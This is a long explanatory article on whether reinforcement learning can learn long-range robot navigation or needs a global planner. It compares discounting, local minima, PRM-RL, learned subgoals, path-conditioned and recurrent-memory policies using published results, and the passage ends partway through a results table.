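# Can reinforcement learning learn long-horizon planning? Local minima, reward design and the role of global planners

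## What reinforcement learning does and what a planner does

Reinforcement learning (RL) methods train a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers disagree about how well this works on long tasks, where the reward for an early choice arrives only after hundreds of further steps. Much of the disagreement concerns robot navigation.

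A wheeled robot faces a long wall, and its goal is just behind the wall. The robot has a laser scanner and knows the direction and distance of the goal, but it has no map, a setting called mapless navigation. If it drives straight towards the goal, it gets stuck at the wall. To reach the goal, it has to drive sideways or even backwards for a while, which takes it further from the goal. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty, in which the move that shortens the distance now may not be part of any route to the goal. Can training by reward teach a robot to move away from its goal now in order to reach it later, even over long distances? Or does the robot need a separate program to work out the route first?

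### States, rewards and values

RL divides time into steps. The state is the complete situation at one step, including where the robot is, how fast it is moving and where the obstacles are. The robot's sensors measure only part of the state, called the observation. An action is what the robot does next, such as setting a forward speed and a turning speed. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions.

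The reward is a single number that the designer's formula assigns to what happens at each step. It may be zero at nearly every step. Gu and colleagues, for instance, give no reward until the end of an episode (one attempt at the task). The reward for succeeding in L steps is then 1 − L/Lmax, where Lmax is the step limit, and a crash or timeout brings a small penalty, such as 0.2.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step t onwards, with later rewards usually discounted:

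Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99. A reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is then worth 0.86 at the start, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the quicker route has the higher return. Murphy also interprets γ as the assumption that the episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. The robot can then expect to go on for about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is called the discount horizon.

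| Discount factor γ | Discount horizon 1/(1 − γ) | The same, at ten steps per second | Steps until 1% of the total weight is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1 second | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 seconds | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 100 seconds | 4,603 |

A reward exactly one discount horizon away still counts for 35 to 37 per cent of its face value, so the horizon is not a cut-off. Many papers, including *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023), call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses the term for the number of steps after which only a chosen small share of the total weight remains. The last column of the table gives this number for a share of 1 per cent, and it is more than four times 1/(1 − γ). Effective horizons from different papers are therefore comparable only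 if the papers define the term the same way.

For the robot at the wall, suppose the detour takes 300 steps and the only reward is 1 at the goal. At the start, that reward is worth 0.74 with γ = 0.999, 0.05 with γ = 0.99, and practically nothing with γ = 0.9. The ranking of routes stays the same in all three cases because a shorter route still has the higher return, but training has to detect a smaller value as γ falls.

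The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both can reflect what happens beyond the next step. For example, a place has a high value if the policy will soon reach the goal from there, regardless of the straight-line distance.

### How RL improves a policy

A policy-gradient method works on the policy directly. The network has adjustable parameters θ, and for each state it outputs a probability for every possible action. The method first runs a batch of episodes. For each action in them it then estimates the advantage A(s, a), which is Q(s, a) minus V(s): how much better this action does than the policy does on average in that state. Finally it shifts the parameters a little in the direction

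∇J(θ) ∝ E[ ∇log π(a|s, θ) · A(s, a) ]

where J is the expected return, π(a|s, θ) is the probability of action a in state s, and E is an average over the states and actions of the episodes. Actions that did better than average become more probable and the others less so, and the cycle starts again. The procedure is hill-climbing, and Cen and Chi stress that the surface it climbs is not concave, so a summit need not be the highest one. According to Murphy, such methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy; stronger theorems exist for restricted cases. The wall shows one practical worry. The update can only reweight actions that occurred in the trials, and if no trial went round the end of the wall, the average contains nothing that speaks for going round.

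A temporal-difference method learns values and gets the policy from them. After every step from state s to state s′ with reward r, it moves the old estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the correction. Picture a corridor of cells with a reward of 1 for entering the last one, γ = 0.9, and all estimates at zero. When the robot first reaches the goal, only the estimate for the cell next to it rises, towards 1. On a later run the cell before that one rises towards 0.9, then the one before towards 0.81, and the news of the goal travels backwards through the corridor. Q-learning, a well-known method of this kind, applies the same correction to Q(s, a) and uses the best action at the next state in the target. The improved policy is then simply to take the action with the highest Q. Murphy warns that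 Q-learning may diverge when a network approximates the values. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, with a policy gradient for the actions and learned values to make the gradient less noisy.

### How a planner finds a route

A* (pronounced "A-star") searches a graph, a set of points joined by connections of known cost, such as a floor plan divided into square cells. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael presented it in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (1968). The algorithm keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet examined. For each cell, it adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, usually the straight-line distance to the goal, and it always examines the cell with the lowest total next. The search at first runs straight into the wall, as the robot did. But the cells to the side are still on the list, and once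 the cells at the wall offer no way forward, those to the side have the lowest totals and the search spreads around the end of the wall. The computer does all this backtracking before the robot moves. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, A* returns the lowest-cost route on the graph.

A probabilistic roadmap planner builds its own graph, which helps when a fine grid would be too large. As Francis, Faust and colleagues (2019) explain in *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, the planner samples random points in obstacle-free space, connects pairs that a short collision-free path can join, and then searches the resulting graph. It usually tests each connection with a line-of-sight check or a local planner that needs little computation, but Francis and colleagues use a trained RL agent instead.

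A* needs a map in the form of a graph with costs. A roadmap planner needs a map detailed enough to tell free space from obstacles, and a way to test whether two points connect. In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) consider this need for a map the main weakness of classical planners, which often struggle where the surroundings are unknown or keep changing. RL needs no map, but it needs a reward and a great many trials, which in practice are mostly run in a simulator.

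Planners minimise cost and RL maximises reward, which are the same problem when reward is negative cost. If a robot receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, without discounting, its return is minus the number of steps. The policy with the highest return therefore takes the shortest route, the one A* would find on the same grid with equal step costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the two approaches by whether they start with a model, meaning a description of what each action leads to. Dynamic programming can compute the value function directly from a known model, whereas RL without a model has to estimate values or policies from sampled experience.

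### Three different things called a local minimum

Critics often object that RL gets stuck in local minima. In this literature, the phrase refers to at least three problems, which need different remedies.

A local optimum in training is a policy that no small change to its parameters improves, although a better policy exists. Suppose the robot has learned to drive up to the wall and stop. Any slight variation makes it scrape the wall and lose reward, and the complete detour differs too much from its current behaviour to be reached by small changes. This local optimum is in the space of network parameters, so a fix should be sought in the training procedure. Yang and colleagues had a similar problem and found that regularisation, which constrains the network during training, was crucial to keep their policy from settling early on an inferior strategy.

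A local minimum in space is a place short of the goal where every move makes the distance signal worse. A controller can get stuck in one even if it does not learn. *Pushing the Limits of Reactive Planning* (2024) shows this with a hand-designed controller that adds a pull towards the goal to a push away from obstacles. In a scanned indoor scene, two of its runs stop at the same spot in front of a wall, with the goal behind it, because the pull and push cancel out. More trials would not help, since the controller does not learn from them. It needs a different signal or a way to override the current one.

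A dead end under partial observation is a blocked route that the robot cannot recognise from its current sensor reading alone. *WildOS* (2026), which presents a navigation system for outdoor robots, includes an experiment with a deliberate dead end. The robot starts at a fork in front of a fence. The left trail looks shorter and points more nearly at the goal, but a parked car blocks it further down. The robot has to turn back, and when it reaches the fork again, the left trail looks as good as before. A policy that responds only to the present view may well take it a second time. Murphy explains that a policy without memory is suboptimal under partial observation because one view can correspond to many situations that require different actions. Even a perfect policy may enter the left trail once, as would a planner whose map lacks the car, but it needs memory to avoid entering again.

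Authors do not always distinguish between a robot getting stuck in a position and its training getting stuck in a local optimum. Gu and colleagues describe a robot "trapped in a locally optimal state". They mean its position, but the phrase could equally describe the training problem.

### Why exact values contain no trap in space

Suppose the robot knew the exact value of every state under the best possible policy. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, that value is minus the geodesic distance, which is the number of steps in the shortest passable route to the goal. From any position n steps from the goal, the first step of a shortest route leads to a position n − 1 steps away, which has a higher value. So every position except the goal has a better neighbour. In front of the wall, that neighbour lies to the side, even though moving there increases the straight-line distance to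 the goal. A robot that always moves to its best neighbour will follow a shortest route to the goal.

Roboticists have long called functions of this sort navigation functions. *Navigation functions*, a page of Steven LaValle's planning textbook, defines one as a function that is zero at the goal, is infinite at exactly the states from which the goal can't be reached, and decreases with the greedy move from every other state. The optimal cost-to-go, which is the optimal value function with its sign reversed, meets these conditions. LaValle (2020), in *Computing navigation functions*, adds that Dijkstra's algorithm, in effect A* without the estimate of the remaining distance, can construct such a function, and that following it reaches the goal in the fewest steps. Similarly, Cen and Chi state that in RL, taking the action with the highest optimal Q in each state is an optimal policy.

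Acting greedily on the optimal value function is globally optimal, so the common complaint that RL is short-sighted because it is greedy is wrong in principle. But this argument assumes exact values and a fully observed state, and a trained robot has neither. At γ = 0.99 with a reward of 1 at the goal, two neighbouring positions about 100 steps away differ in value by less than 0.004, and an estimation error of that size can send the robot the wrong way. The dispute is therefore about what RL finds in practice, with finite trials, approximate values and limited sensors.

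Some researchers, including Francis and colleagues, use a global planner to find a route on a map and RL only for the short stretches between waypoints, because long episodes with rare rewards are hard to train on and short-range agents get stuck behind wide barriers. Others, including Yang and colleagues, argue that a single policy with a suitable memory, trained to turn sensor input into motion, can learn mapping and planning implicitly. A third view is that RL should also learn to divide the work, with a high-level policy that chooses subgoals and a low-level policy that reaches them.

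## The case for giving the robot a global planner

Researchers who pair RL with a global planner usually agree that RL works well at short range, where a trained policy can handle noisy sensors and unexpected obstacles without equations for either. They object that the policy has no information about the layout of the building or city. *Hybrid Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robot Navigation* (Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky, 2025) gives the example of a delivery robot travelling several kilometres of pavement. A* finds the route on a street map but reacts poorly to unmapped moving obstacles such as cyclists. A learned policy can avoid the cyclists, but it often gets stuck among the buildings and never reaches a distant goal. The paper therefore uses a global planner for the route and a learned policy for avoiding obstacles along it. *Learning-Based Motion Planning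 for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2015 to 2025, describes the same division, in which a classical planner gives long-range guidance and a learned module avoids collisions and respects the robot's limits of movement.

In these papers, "local minima" means local minima in space, and sometimes dead ends under partial observation. Comparing robots with and without a planner does not show whether training gets stuck in a local optimum, which is a separate question.

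### How PRM-RL works

PRM-RL combines a probabilistic roadmap with a learned policy. Faust, Ramirez and colleagues introduced it in *PRM-RL* (2017), with indoor routes of up to 215 m and cargo flights of over 1,000 m. Francis and colleagues later gave it a better policy and tested it in larger buildings. Their version works as follows:

1. RL trains a policy to drive to a nearby goal on one small floor plan, 23 by 18 m. The policy receives 64 laser distances and the relative position of the goal, and sets the robot's forward and turning speed five times a second. An automated search tunes the reward.
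2. A computer scatters random points over the floor plan of the building where the robot will work.
3. For each pair of points up to 10 m apart, a simulator sends the policy from one to the other 20 times, with noise in the sensors. The program joins the two points only if the policy arrives in at least 90 per cent of the trials. The strictest setting requires all 20.
4. A graph search finds the shortest chain of connections from start to goal.
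5. The policy receives the first point of the chain as its goal. Once the robot is close enough, the policy receives the next one, and so on.

Only the third step is unusual. An ordinary roadmap joins two points if the straight line between them is free of obstacles. PRM-RL can also join points on either side of a corner, because the policy can drive around it, and it leaves out passages that look wide enough on the floor plan but where the policy tends to crash. Two robots with different abilities therefore get different roadmaps of the same floor.

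Francis and colleagues use a calculation with illustrative numbers to show why the policy should not be left to judge the danger for itself as it drives. In their example, the policy keeps a fixed distance from walls, but noise still gives it a 0.05 per cent chance per step of hitting a wall beside it. In a corridor with a wall on each side, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Over 200 steps, the robot survives 90 per cent of the time beside one wall and 82 per cent of the time in the corridor. Both places look safe at any single step, so a policy that relies on its current scan will be overconfident about the corridor. Twenty simulated trips are likely to expose the difference. Francis and colleagues concede that one could design a policy to handle this particular case, but they argue that no prediction from local readings can guarantee the safety of a whole route.

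### The tests in office buildings

Francis and colleagues tested the system in simulation on the floor plans of three office buildings, the longest 183 by 66 m. The shortest possible routes were between 1.5 and 100 m long. They compared the system with the learned policy on its own and with roadmaps that used simpler controllers. All the roadmaps in this table have the same number of points, except in the row marked sparse.

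| Route from | Controller | Success |
|---|---|---|
| No planner | Learned policy | 8.5% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Drives straight to each waypoint | 9.5% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Potential field (pull to the waypoint, push from obstacles) | 28.1% |
| Straight-line roadmap | Dynamic Window Approach | 40.1% |
| PRM-RL roadmap, sparse | Learned policy | 86.5% |
| PRM-RL roadmap, dense | Learned policy | 91.7% |

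The Dynamic Window Approach (DWA) is a classical local planner. At each moment it considers the speeds the robot can reach next and picks one that makes progress without a collision. Its runs were safe but slow, and it tended to loop in U-shaped spaces, so even its successful paths averaged more than six times the length of the shortest path.

The second row shows that good routes were of little use without good driving. A robot with a map and a route, but with a controller that only drives straight, did hardly better than a policy with no map. The quality of the policy also mattered within PRM-RL. The 2017 version, with a hand-tuned policy, reached 49 per cent on sparse roadmaps, compared with 86.5 per cent for the newer version.

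PRM-RL's large lead over DWA is harder to explain. The learned policy tolerated noise far better. With large errors in the laser readings (a standard deviation of 0.9 m), PRM-RL's success fell by 28 per cent, while the success of the roadmaps with DWA or a potential field dropped below 1 per cent. But PRM-RL's roadmap was also tailored to its policy. Francis and colleagues checked whether the learned policy could drive the connections on its roadmap but did not do the same for DWA, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the better controller with the benefit of testing the connections.

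### What the 8.5 per cent measures

The first row of the table does not show that RL cannot learn long routes. The unaided policy had no floor plan, and Francis and colleagues call its poor result unsurprising for that reason. It had trained on a single map of 23 by 18 m, and its useful range was about 10 m. The network received only the latest laser scan, so it could not remember dead ends. Any policy with these limits would have trouble in a building 183 m long, however well its training had gone. The routes the unaided policy completed averaged 14 m.

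Francis and colleagues also tested the same policy on small maze-like maps and two copies of physical test sites, modelled on another group's experiments. There it reached the goal more than 90 per cent of the time on its own, and a dense roadmap raised this only to 94.6 per cent. The planner therefore added less than five percentage points on these maps, compared with 83 in the office buildings. The difference shows how much guidance helps a short-range policy on routes beyond its range.

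A fairer test of what RL can learn would train the unaided policy on long routes as well. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky came closer to this. Their simulator uses real city maps, each 200 m by 200 m, with goals at least 150 m from the start in a straight line. The streets are filled with adults, children and cyclists who do not notice the robot. They trained three policies for the same number of episodes. Two received no route and reached the goal in 64.9 and 52.4 per cent of the test episodes. The third received checkpoints 15 m apart along an A* route, with a small reward for each checkpoint it passed, and reached the goal in 83.6 per cent.

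The planner clearly helped here too, but a policy without a route still reached most goals 150 m or more away. City blocks may be easier to get round than office walls, and nobody has run these policies on a real robot, so the figures do not transfer directly to the office tests. When Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky kept the checkpoints in the policy's input but stopped rewarding it for following them, success dropped to 61.5 per cent, no better than the stronger policy without a route. In this system, the route helped only when training also rewarded the policy for following it.

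### Real robots and longer chains

Francis and colleagues also drove real robots more than 5.8 km in total at three sites. At the first, an office, 85.2 per cent of 27 runs succeeded. At the second, three of eight runs succeeded with a sparse roadmap, while a dense roadmap built with the strictest setting had a success rate of 84.6 per cent over 13 runs, including one of 221 m. At the third, a mock living room, 128 runs had success rates of 85.9 per cent with a sparse roadmap and 92.2 per cent with a dense one. There were few runs at the first two sites, but overall the robots did nearly as well as the simulation had predicted, with an average gap of about seven percentage points.

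The largest test, also in simulation, used a map of four connected buildings measuring 288 by 163 m. The roadmap took 300 computer processes four days to build and had 689,000 connections. On routes of up to 1,000 m, the robot reached its goal 57.3 per cent of the time. It succeeded 82.3 per cent of the time with the default test settings, under which routes generally did not cross the bridge between buildings.

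Success falls with distance even when a planner supplies the route, because the robot can fail on the way to each waypoint. If the policy completes one leg with probability p, and the legs are independent, it completes n legs with probability pⁿ. Francis and colleagues estimate p from the 20 trial runs as (successes + 1)/22, which gives an expected reliability of 95.5 per cent for a connection that passed all 20 and about 86 per cent for one that passed 18. The average route in the 2017 tests had 10.25 waypoints. Over that many legs, the expected success rate is 62 per cent if every connection passed all 20 trials and 22 per cent if every connection passed 18.

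These estimates are too pessimistic, since the sparse roadmaps, with their 90 per cent threshold, succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time in the office buildings. Presumably most connections are more reliable than the threshold requires. But the risk of failure still accumulates with each leg. At 99 per cent per leg, a route of 50 legs succeeds only 61 per cent of the time. A planner removes the need to discover the route by trial and error, but the robot still has to drive all of it. Replanning after a failed leg would help, but PRM-RL does not do this.

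### Searching over learned distances

PRM-RL needs a floor plan or a map made with a robot's own sensors. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach et al., 2019) shows how to search for a route without either. The method starts with a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an input. If the reward is −1 per step, the policy's value function, with the sign reversed, estimates the number of steps to a goal. The estimate tends to be good for nearby goals and poor for distant ones.

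Many RL programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience reused for training. The method takes observations from this buffer, such as camera images, as the points of a graph. It uses the value function to estimate the distance between each pair, discards connections too long to trust, and searches for the shortest chain to the goal. The policy then heads for the first observation in the chain. If the policy is reliable over 20 steps, it can reach a goal 100 steps away in five legs, even if it fails when given that goal directly.

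Nobody has to draw a map, but the buffer must contain observations from all along the route, so the robot must have been there before. Estimated distances also introduce an error that PRM-RL largely avoids by driving each connection in simulation. If the value function wrongly puts two points on opposite sides of a wall only a few steps apart, the search will choose this false shortcut because it looks for the shortest chain. Eysenbach and colleagues guard against this by training several value networks, which are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

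All the information in this graph came from RL, and the search only joins short distances into a long one. Temporal-difference learning does the same in principle when it passes information about a goal backwards from state to state, and with exact values the search would be unnecessary. The success of such a method is therefore evidence that learned values are unreliable over long distances in practice, but weaker evidence that RL needs a planner in principle.

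### Subgoals without a global planner

Gu and colleagues' Local-Minimum Escaper (LME) is a useful comparison for judging how much of the benefit comes from knowing the whole map. LME is a hand-written program that chooses subgoals from the current laser scan alone. It scatters candidate points within the scanner's range and scores each one. A candidate scores well if it is near the goal, roughly straight ahead, and reachable in a straight line, and if nothing in the scan blocks the line from there to the goal. It loses points if the path to it crosses one of the robot's last eight positions.

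The remaining criterion helps the robot get around walls. The program treats laser points as one obstacle if the gaps between them are too narrow for the robot. When such an obstacle blocks the view of the goal, the program gives higher scores to candidates near whichever end of the obstacle is at the smaller angle from the goal's direction. Gu and colleagues wrote the criteria themselves and used an optimiser to find the weights, which took about an hour and a half of simulation on a desktop computer. Any local planner can drive the robot to the highest-scoring candidate.

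They tested this on 100 difficult maps from BARN, the Benchmark for Autonomous Robot Navigation, in which a simulated robot has to cross tightly cluttered courses. One of the local planners was DRL-DCLP, a policy that other researchers had trained with RL and that Gu and colleagues did not retrain.

| DRL-DCLP on the BARN maps | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 71.3% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
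| With LME subgoals | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| With a global planner | 88.0% | 6.3% | 5.7% |

Most of the improvement is a reduction in timeouts, the failure one would expect from a robot that is stuck rather than clumsy. *Beyond Visibility Limits* (2025), which presents a different learned local planner, also reports timeouts on BARN and attributes them to the benchmark's heavy reliance on global planning. Gu and colleagues' result suggests a weaker requirement, since subgoals chosen from the local view brought nearly all of the global planner's gain. The same subgoals also raised DWA from 60.7 to 86.0 per cent. Even a very simple controller that turns towards the subgoal and then drives forward reached 88.3 per cent with LME.

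Gu and colleagues took the last row of the table from DRL-DCLP's own paper and did not run that test themselves. A difference of two points between separate experiments means little, so it is safer to say that LME and a global planner helped by similar amounts on these maps.

The same learned policy did much better when another program directed it, which is good evidence for dividing the work but poor evidence that the other program must know the whole map. The map may matter more on larger sites, because LME stores only eight steps, or 1.6 seconds at the rate of its training simulator, and would not recognise a dead end it had left a minute earlier. Still, DRL-DCLP got stuck in all four real obstacle courses when it drove alone and got through all of them with LME.

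Robots outside the laboratory had already used a learned local planner with a conventional global one. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes a city navigation system for a robot with wheels on its legs. The global planner provides the route, a high-level learned policy steers past nearby obstacles, and a low-level learned policy moves the legs and wheels. The deployment shows that this combination is practical, though a single policy might also have done the same job.

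### When the waypoints are wrong

A robot that follows waypoints depends on their quality, and they may be poor if the map is out of date. In PRM-RL the roadmap stays fixed once it is complete, so if a wall is added later, the roadmap still includes connections that the wall blocks. Shen and colleagues describe algorithms such as D* Lite, which repair only the affected part of a route when new information arrives. But the robot must first notice the change and enter it on the map correctly, or the repaired route may also be wrong.

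A waypoint may also be unreachable from the start. *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (Haro, Richter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of routes planned from inaccurate remote sensing data. If a waypoint lies inside a hedge that the planner classified as open ground, a policy that receives only this waypoint keeps steering toward it. The policy has no information about the rest of the route, so it cannot determine that the waypoint is safe to skip.

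The robot may also miss a good waypoint. PRM-RL moves on to the next waypoint only after the robot has come close enough to the current one. If the robot swerves to avoid a pedestrian and ends up nearer to the next waypoint, it still has to turn back. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this failure. With 40 simulated pedestrians in the office buildings, success fell to 53.1 per cent, though missed waypoints are probably only part of the reason. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky describe a looser rule that gives the policy the nearest checkpoint beyond the last one it visited, so the robot can skip a checkpoint it has missed.

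Haro and colleagues go further and treat the route as advice. Their policy receives a depth image, the position of the final goal, and the whole planned path as 15 waypoints. It is rewarded for reaching the goal but not for staying on the path, and it gets a bonus for taking a shortcut that skips part of the path. During training, some paths are the best that A* can find and others contain deliberate detours. Random shifts of up to 1 m also move the waypoints, occasionally into obstacles, so following the path blindly would often fail.

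Haro and colleagues trained their policy on areas of 30 by 30 m and tested it on areas of 50 by 50 m. In the hardest test, the paths were 1.25 to 3.33 times as long as necessary, with waypoints up to 2 m out of place. For comparison, they trained a second policy only on perfect paths and without the shortcut bonus, and it learned to follow paths rigidly. In the hardest test, this second policy reached 63 per cent of the goals when the best route was under 10 m, but only 5 per cent when it was 60 to 70 m. The full policy fell from 89 to 70 per cent over the same range.

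The displaced waypoints in training seem to have mattered most. A version trained with detours and the shortcut bonus but without displaced waypoints never got above 29 per cent in any distance group. One weakness of the approach is that how far the policy relies on a path depends on the paths it was trained on, and Haro and colleagues acknowledge that it has no explicit way of telling a reliable path from an unreliable one while it drives. The fixed number of waypoints may also be too small for routes of several hundred metres. On a real wheeled quadruped, the policy completed two indoor routes of just over 90 m.

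The overall comparison is with a recurrent policy that is given no path. The last column scores a failed run as 0 and a successful run as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance driven, so it measures both success and efficiency.

| Policy | Success | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|
| No path | 83% | 0.75 |
| Path-conditioned, best path | 87% | 0.82 |
| Path-conditioned, bad path | 83% | 0.74 |

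With a good path, the robot wanders somewhat less, and a bad path does almost no harm. But even the best path raises the success rate by only four percentage points, compared with 83 in Francis and colleagues' office buildings. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the robots and maps differ. Still, the policy without a path has a memory and was trained on whole routes, which leaves much less for a planner to add.

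## The case for one policy that learns the whole route

Researchers who favour a single policy expect it to do most of what a planner does if it has a memory and trains on whole routes. Haro and colleagues' policy without a path had a memory and was trained this way. These researchers think many failures that look like bad planning happen because the robot cannot remember where it has been, has trained too little, or has lost track of its own position.

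They also see drawbacks in separating the planner from the controller. Yang and colleagues point out that building a map takes time, so a fast robot acts on an outdated one. Engineers also write the rules for which ground is passable and how much of the past to keep, and the controller never receives the information those rules leave out.

In this section, "local minimum" usually means a dead end under partial observation. A local optimum in training comes up once, in Yang and colleagues' work on regularisation.

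### Why a robot without memory can drive in circles

A deterministic policy whose only input is the current sensor reading always takes the same action for the same reading. If nothing in the surroundings moves, a robot that returns to an earlier position, heading and speed will therefore repeat the same loop and never reach the goal.

Such a robot takes the blocked trail every time it returns to the fork with the parked car. More training could teach the policy to avoid trails that look like this one, but it would then also avoid them where they are the right choice.

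Real robots never repeat a situation exactly, and a policy with some randomness in its actions may leave the loop by chance. Some rules without memory also work well. For example, a robot that always keeps the wall on its right gets out of any dead end, although it circles a free-standing block forever.

A recurrent network adds a memory, a list of numbers h that the network updates at every step from the new input x and its own previous value: hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). The action depends on h, so when the robot returns to the fork with the same x but a different h, the policy can choose the other trail. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), in which learned gates set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) is similar but simpler. A cruder alternative is to give the policy its last few readings at once, but then the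 input no longer includes a dead end once the robot has driven far enough away.

A recurrent network can avoid the loop but is not guaranteed to, because it must still learn what to store, often from the reward alone.

### What 2.5 billion steps of training achieved

In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) tested how much an LSTM policy could improve at PointGoal navigation with more training. A simulated robot starts in a scanned home or office that was not used in training and must reach a point such as 5 m north and 10 m east of its start. It has a camera and a sensor that gives its exact position and heading, but no map. It can move forward 0.25 m, turn by 10 degrees, or stop, and it must stop within 0.2 m of the target.

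DD-PPO is a distributed form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Wijmans and colleagues gathered experience with copies of the policy on 64 graphics processors and averaged their gradients. This let them run 2.5 billion steps in under three days, equivalent to about 80 years of experience at one step per second.

The amount of training had already changed the outcome of earlier comparisons. In one benchmark, learned robots trained for 5 million steps did worse than a classical system with a map and a planner. Another group trained for 75 million steps and found the reverse. Wijmans and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to about 1 billion steps, although 100 million were enough to reach 90 per cent of the final performance.

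The table gives results on the validation buildings. The last column again measures both success and efficiency.

| Robot | Success | Success weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, heads straight for the goal | 23% | 0.23 |
| Learned, position sensor only | 97.3% | 0.73 |
| Hand-written, builds a map and plans | 97.6% | 0.92 |
| Learned, colour camera | 99.1% | 0.93 |
| Learned, depth camera | 99.7% | 0.97 |

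Heading straight for the goal failed in about three quarters of the episodes, so most of them required going round an obstacle. The learned policy without a camera still reached 97.3 per cent of its goals. It could presumably detect a wall when its position stopped changing. With exact position, a memory and enough training, the policy could therefore get past obstacles without a planner or sight.

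The policy with a depth camera took routes about 3 per cent less efficient than the shortest possible. No method can guarantee such efficiency in an unknown building, because some layouts force even a perfect explorer to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that the policy learned regularities in how people lay out homes and offices. On routes of 20 to 25 m, it had a path-weighted score of 0.95, compared with 0.3 for the policy without a camera, so the depth images mattered most on the longer routes.

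The task that Wijmans and colleagues describe as essentially solved was limited. Most episodes were only 2 to 12 m long, and the hand-written mapping system's success rate was only about two percentage points lower. The training reward also used the geodesic distance to the goal, which the simulator computed from a complete model of the building. One building's scan was missing a whole wall, and a robot that entered that spot almost never left. A robot with only a colour camera and no position sensor had a path-weighted score of 0 after 100 million training steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

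### Taking away the exact position

Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, removed the position sensor and added noise to the camera and the movements. The 2019 methods, applied directly under these conditions, had earlier succeeded about 5 per cent of the time. When Partsey and colleagues first restored the exact position but kept the noise, the robot succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time in the validation buildings. Nearly all the difficulty therefore came from the robot not knowing where it was.

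They then trained a separate network to estimate the robot's movement from two successive images and the action between them. The program adds up these estimates to track the target's position. With more training data and a better network, success rose from 64 to 96 per cent without any change to the navigation policy. The system scored 94 per cent on the test set of a public challenge in 2021.

Because only the position estimate changed, this experiment is good evidence that an apparent navigation failure can be a sensing failure. It is weaker evidence for training everything as one policy, since a separate module estimated the position. That module also worked less well in new surroundings. On a different collection of scanned buildings, the success rate was 79.4 per cent, compared with 94.4 per cent when the exact position was given. On a real robot, one run in nine succeeded. The robot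 covered 92 per cent of the way to the goal on average and had most trouble stopping close enough.

Partsey and colleagues also leave open the possibility that a robot may need a map to correct its estimated position, even if it does not need one to choose its direction. Small errors in estimated movement add up over a long route.

### A memory that allows for the robot's own movement

Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary recurrent networks store the right kind of information for navigation. In their memory test, a simulated robot moves at random and at each step observes one landmark's position relative to itself and a label of 0 or 1. The network receives these observations and the robot's movement. At the end, it has to recall every label and work out where every landmark now lies relative to the robot. Over 15 steps, the LSTM recalled all the labels but misplaced the landmarks,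 especially those seen early. Newer recurrent designs, including Mamba, did even worse on positions.

The two tasks differ because a label stays the same when the robot moves, whereas a position does not. If the robot turns 90 degrees to the right, a pillar that was straight ahead is now on its left. Every stored position needs a correction at every step, and for a turn this means multiplying coordinates by factors that depend on the angle. The LSTM prepares new memory content g mainly by adding:

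gₜ = tanh(W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here W₁, W₂ and b are learned numbers, and the function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. The gates then mix g into the stored memory. Yang and colleagues' spatially enhanced recurrent unit (SRU) computes an extra term s from the current input, which includes the robot's movement, and multiplies by it:

sₜ = W₃xₜ + b₃

gₜ = tanh(sₜ ⊙ (W₁xₜ + W₂hₜ₋₁ + b))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so the current movement can now rescale what the old memory contributes. Training has to find suitable values for W₃, because nobody programs the geometry. Yang and colleagues arrived at the formula partly by trial and error. With it, errors in the landmark test stayed low even for the earliest observations. Their best version also changes the gates.

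Yang and colleagues then trained navigation policies for a robot with wheels on its legs. The robot has one forward-facing depth camera with a range of 10 m, and a separate localisation module gives it the goal's relative position at every step. The policy sets the robot's speed and turning rate five times a second, and another learned controller moves the legs. The policies differed only in their recurrent unit. They tested the best policy for each type of unit over 4,800 episodes in 120 new simulated environments.

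| Environment | LSTM | GRU | SRU, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 33.1% | 35.7% | 82.8% |
| Maze | 70.3% | 68.1% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 73.6% | 81.0% |
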